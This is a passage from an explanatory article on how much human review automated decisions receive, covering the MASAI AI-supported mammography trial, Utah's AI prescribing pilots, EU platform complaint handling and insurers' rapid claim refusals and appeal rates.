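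The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, from two readings per woman to roughly 1.1.

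The danger was that cancers would be missed in women whose mammograms had only one reader. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

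| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the first row as a 12% reduction. The counts behind it are 82 cancers and 93, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they just managed it. The higher share of cancers found at screening is firmer evidence of a benefit.

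Detecting more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that MASAI measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of scanner, with fairly experienced radiologists. Because the software both chose whose scans got a second reader and marked suspicious areas, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. The marks may have helped compensate for the loss of a second reader.

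The software's scores are a far from perfect guide to who needs a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined old mammograms and found that a version numbered 1.7, like the one in MASAI, gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers that screening had found but only 45.0% of those that turned up later. A newer version raised the share to 93.5% for cancers found at screening but left it almost unchanged for the later ones. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women with these later cancers would have had only one reader.

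MASAI limited only the second human opinion, so patients would still have had one person read their scans. A bank that lets its model decide the clear cases leaves those cases with no human review. Many Swedish regions have already begun to use MASAI's method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Utah's prescribing pilots and the limits of sampling

Utah is testing a different way to save doctors' time, which starts with full review and then reduces it. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults pay $4.99 a month and upload photos of their face. The system can choose only from treatments the company approved in advance.

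A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, physicians check each decision after the system issues the prescription. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) says this stage lasts up to the 500th patient, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* cites Nolla's medical adviser as saying it covers roughly the next 500. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample.

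Two other companies in Utah are following similar plans for renewing existing prescriptions. The table draws on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises the pilots; Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*; and Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company.

| Pilot | A doctor checks first | A doctor checks afterwards | Later |
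|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | 100 patients | The next 400 to 500 | Weekly sample |
| Doctronic, renewals of 192 drugs | 250 patients | The next 1,000 | 5–10% of decisions each month |
| Legion, renewals | 250 requests | The next 1,000 | Monthly random sample |

Legion must also meet a standard at each stage, with doctors agreeing with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases. That rate might not meet Legion's standard, although doctors may reasonably disagree more often about a new treatment than about a renewal.

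About three months into the Doctronic pilot, a doctor or other licensed practitioner still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits either. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

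Checking a random sample protects patients as a group because it can reveal that a system has gone wrong. Suppose an AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and doctors check 50 at random. If a software update makes 10% of the prescriptions wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one wrong prescription is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But if a fault affects only one patient in 200, perhaps people with an unusual skin condition, the chance in a given week is 22%. Checking more cases from groups in which mistakes are likely or serious would help.

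Reviewing a sample does little for any particular patient. If 2% of the 1,000 prescriptions are wrong, 20 people get the wrong treatment and the doctors find one on average, possibly after that person has started using it. The other 19 benefit only if the company traces the fault and searches its past cases for similar errors.

Acne treatment is a fairly safe place to accept this, because patients can see whether their skin improves. Nolla has weekly check-ins with its patients and refers those who are not improving to a clinician, whereas refused loan applicants have no such check.

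### Complaints about online posts

Social media companies make too many decisions to have a person check each one in advance, so most human review happens after a complaint. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to give users at least six months to contest a post's removal or an account's suspension, free of charge. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

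European Commission figures suggest that users contest tens of millions of decisions a year and that platforms reverse roughly a third of those. In November 2023, Reuters reported that X had 2,294 moderators for the EU, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. These moderators also have much other work besides reviewing contested decisions.

Whether such numbers are enough depends on the time spent on each complaint. A moderator who spends a little over two minutes on each can decide 200 a day, or 46,000 in a 230-day year, so 30 million complaints would take about 650 people. If each complaint got 40 minutes, as Dina's application did, the same number would take nearly 11,000 people. Two minutes may be enough for an obviously harmless holiday photograph but not for a satirical post in a regional dialect. The law allows even less time, since staff who supervise a system need not read every complaint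 themselves.

### Seconds per insurance claim

American health insurance shows how far review time can fall. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software picked out claims in which the test or treatment did not match the diagnosis, according to a list, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches.

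At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said the process was meant to speed up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures, and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. That does make the reviews less urgent, but patients could still be billed for a claim that no doctor had properly considered.

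Patients have also sued UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long an elderly person will need care after leaving hospital. They say the company used it to cut off payment too early and that it is wrong 90% of the time. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps staff plan care and does not decide what the insurance covers. In 2025, federal judges allowed parts of this lawsuit and one against Cigna to go ahead, without ruling on whether either company had broken the law.

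The 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and the plaintiffs estimate that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all refusals could be much lower.

Since January 2025, California has required insurers to have a doctor or other qualified professional make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Such a law prevents software from refusing care on its own, but unless it also requires a real examination of each case, an insurer with too few doctors can comply by giving each doctor more refusals to sign.

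### Who asks for a review

Offering review only to those who ask keeps the number of cases down, but it leaves out people who are unwilling or unable to complain. The health research organisation KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims refused in 2023 by insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace. The insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that patients appealed.

In Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older Americans, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment that year, also according to KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures include decisions by people as well as software, so they do not measure how accurate any algorithm is.

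Much depends on who appeals. Appeals reversed about 306,000 refusals, but 2.8 million refusals were never contested. Even if only a fifth of those were wrong, that would be about 565,000 mistakes, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected.

People who don't appeal may still be dissatisfied. Some don't know they can appeal, and others, like many of the people Michigan falsely accused of fraud, find out only after the deadline. Someone who is seriously ill may lack the energy to collect medical records, and an immigrant may struggle with a letter in legal English.

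An organisation that makes it easier to appeal, with a plain letter, a longer deadline or a single button to press, must expect more appeals. If everyone refused by a Medicare Advantage insurer had appealed, the insurers would have had more than eight times as many appeals to decide. An organisation that promises everyone a review but hires only enough reviewers for the few who now ask would soon fall behind, like the team that gets 110 cases a day and can clear 100.
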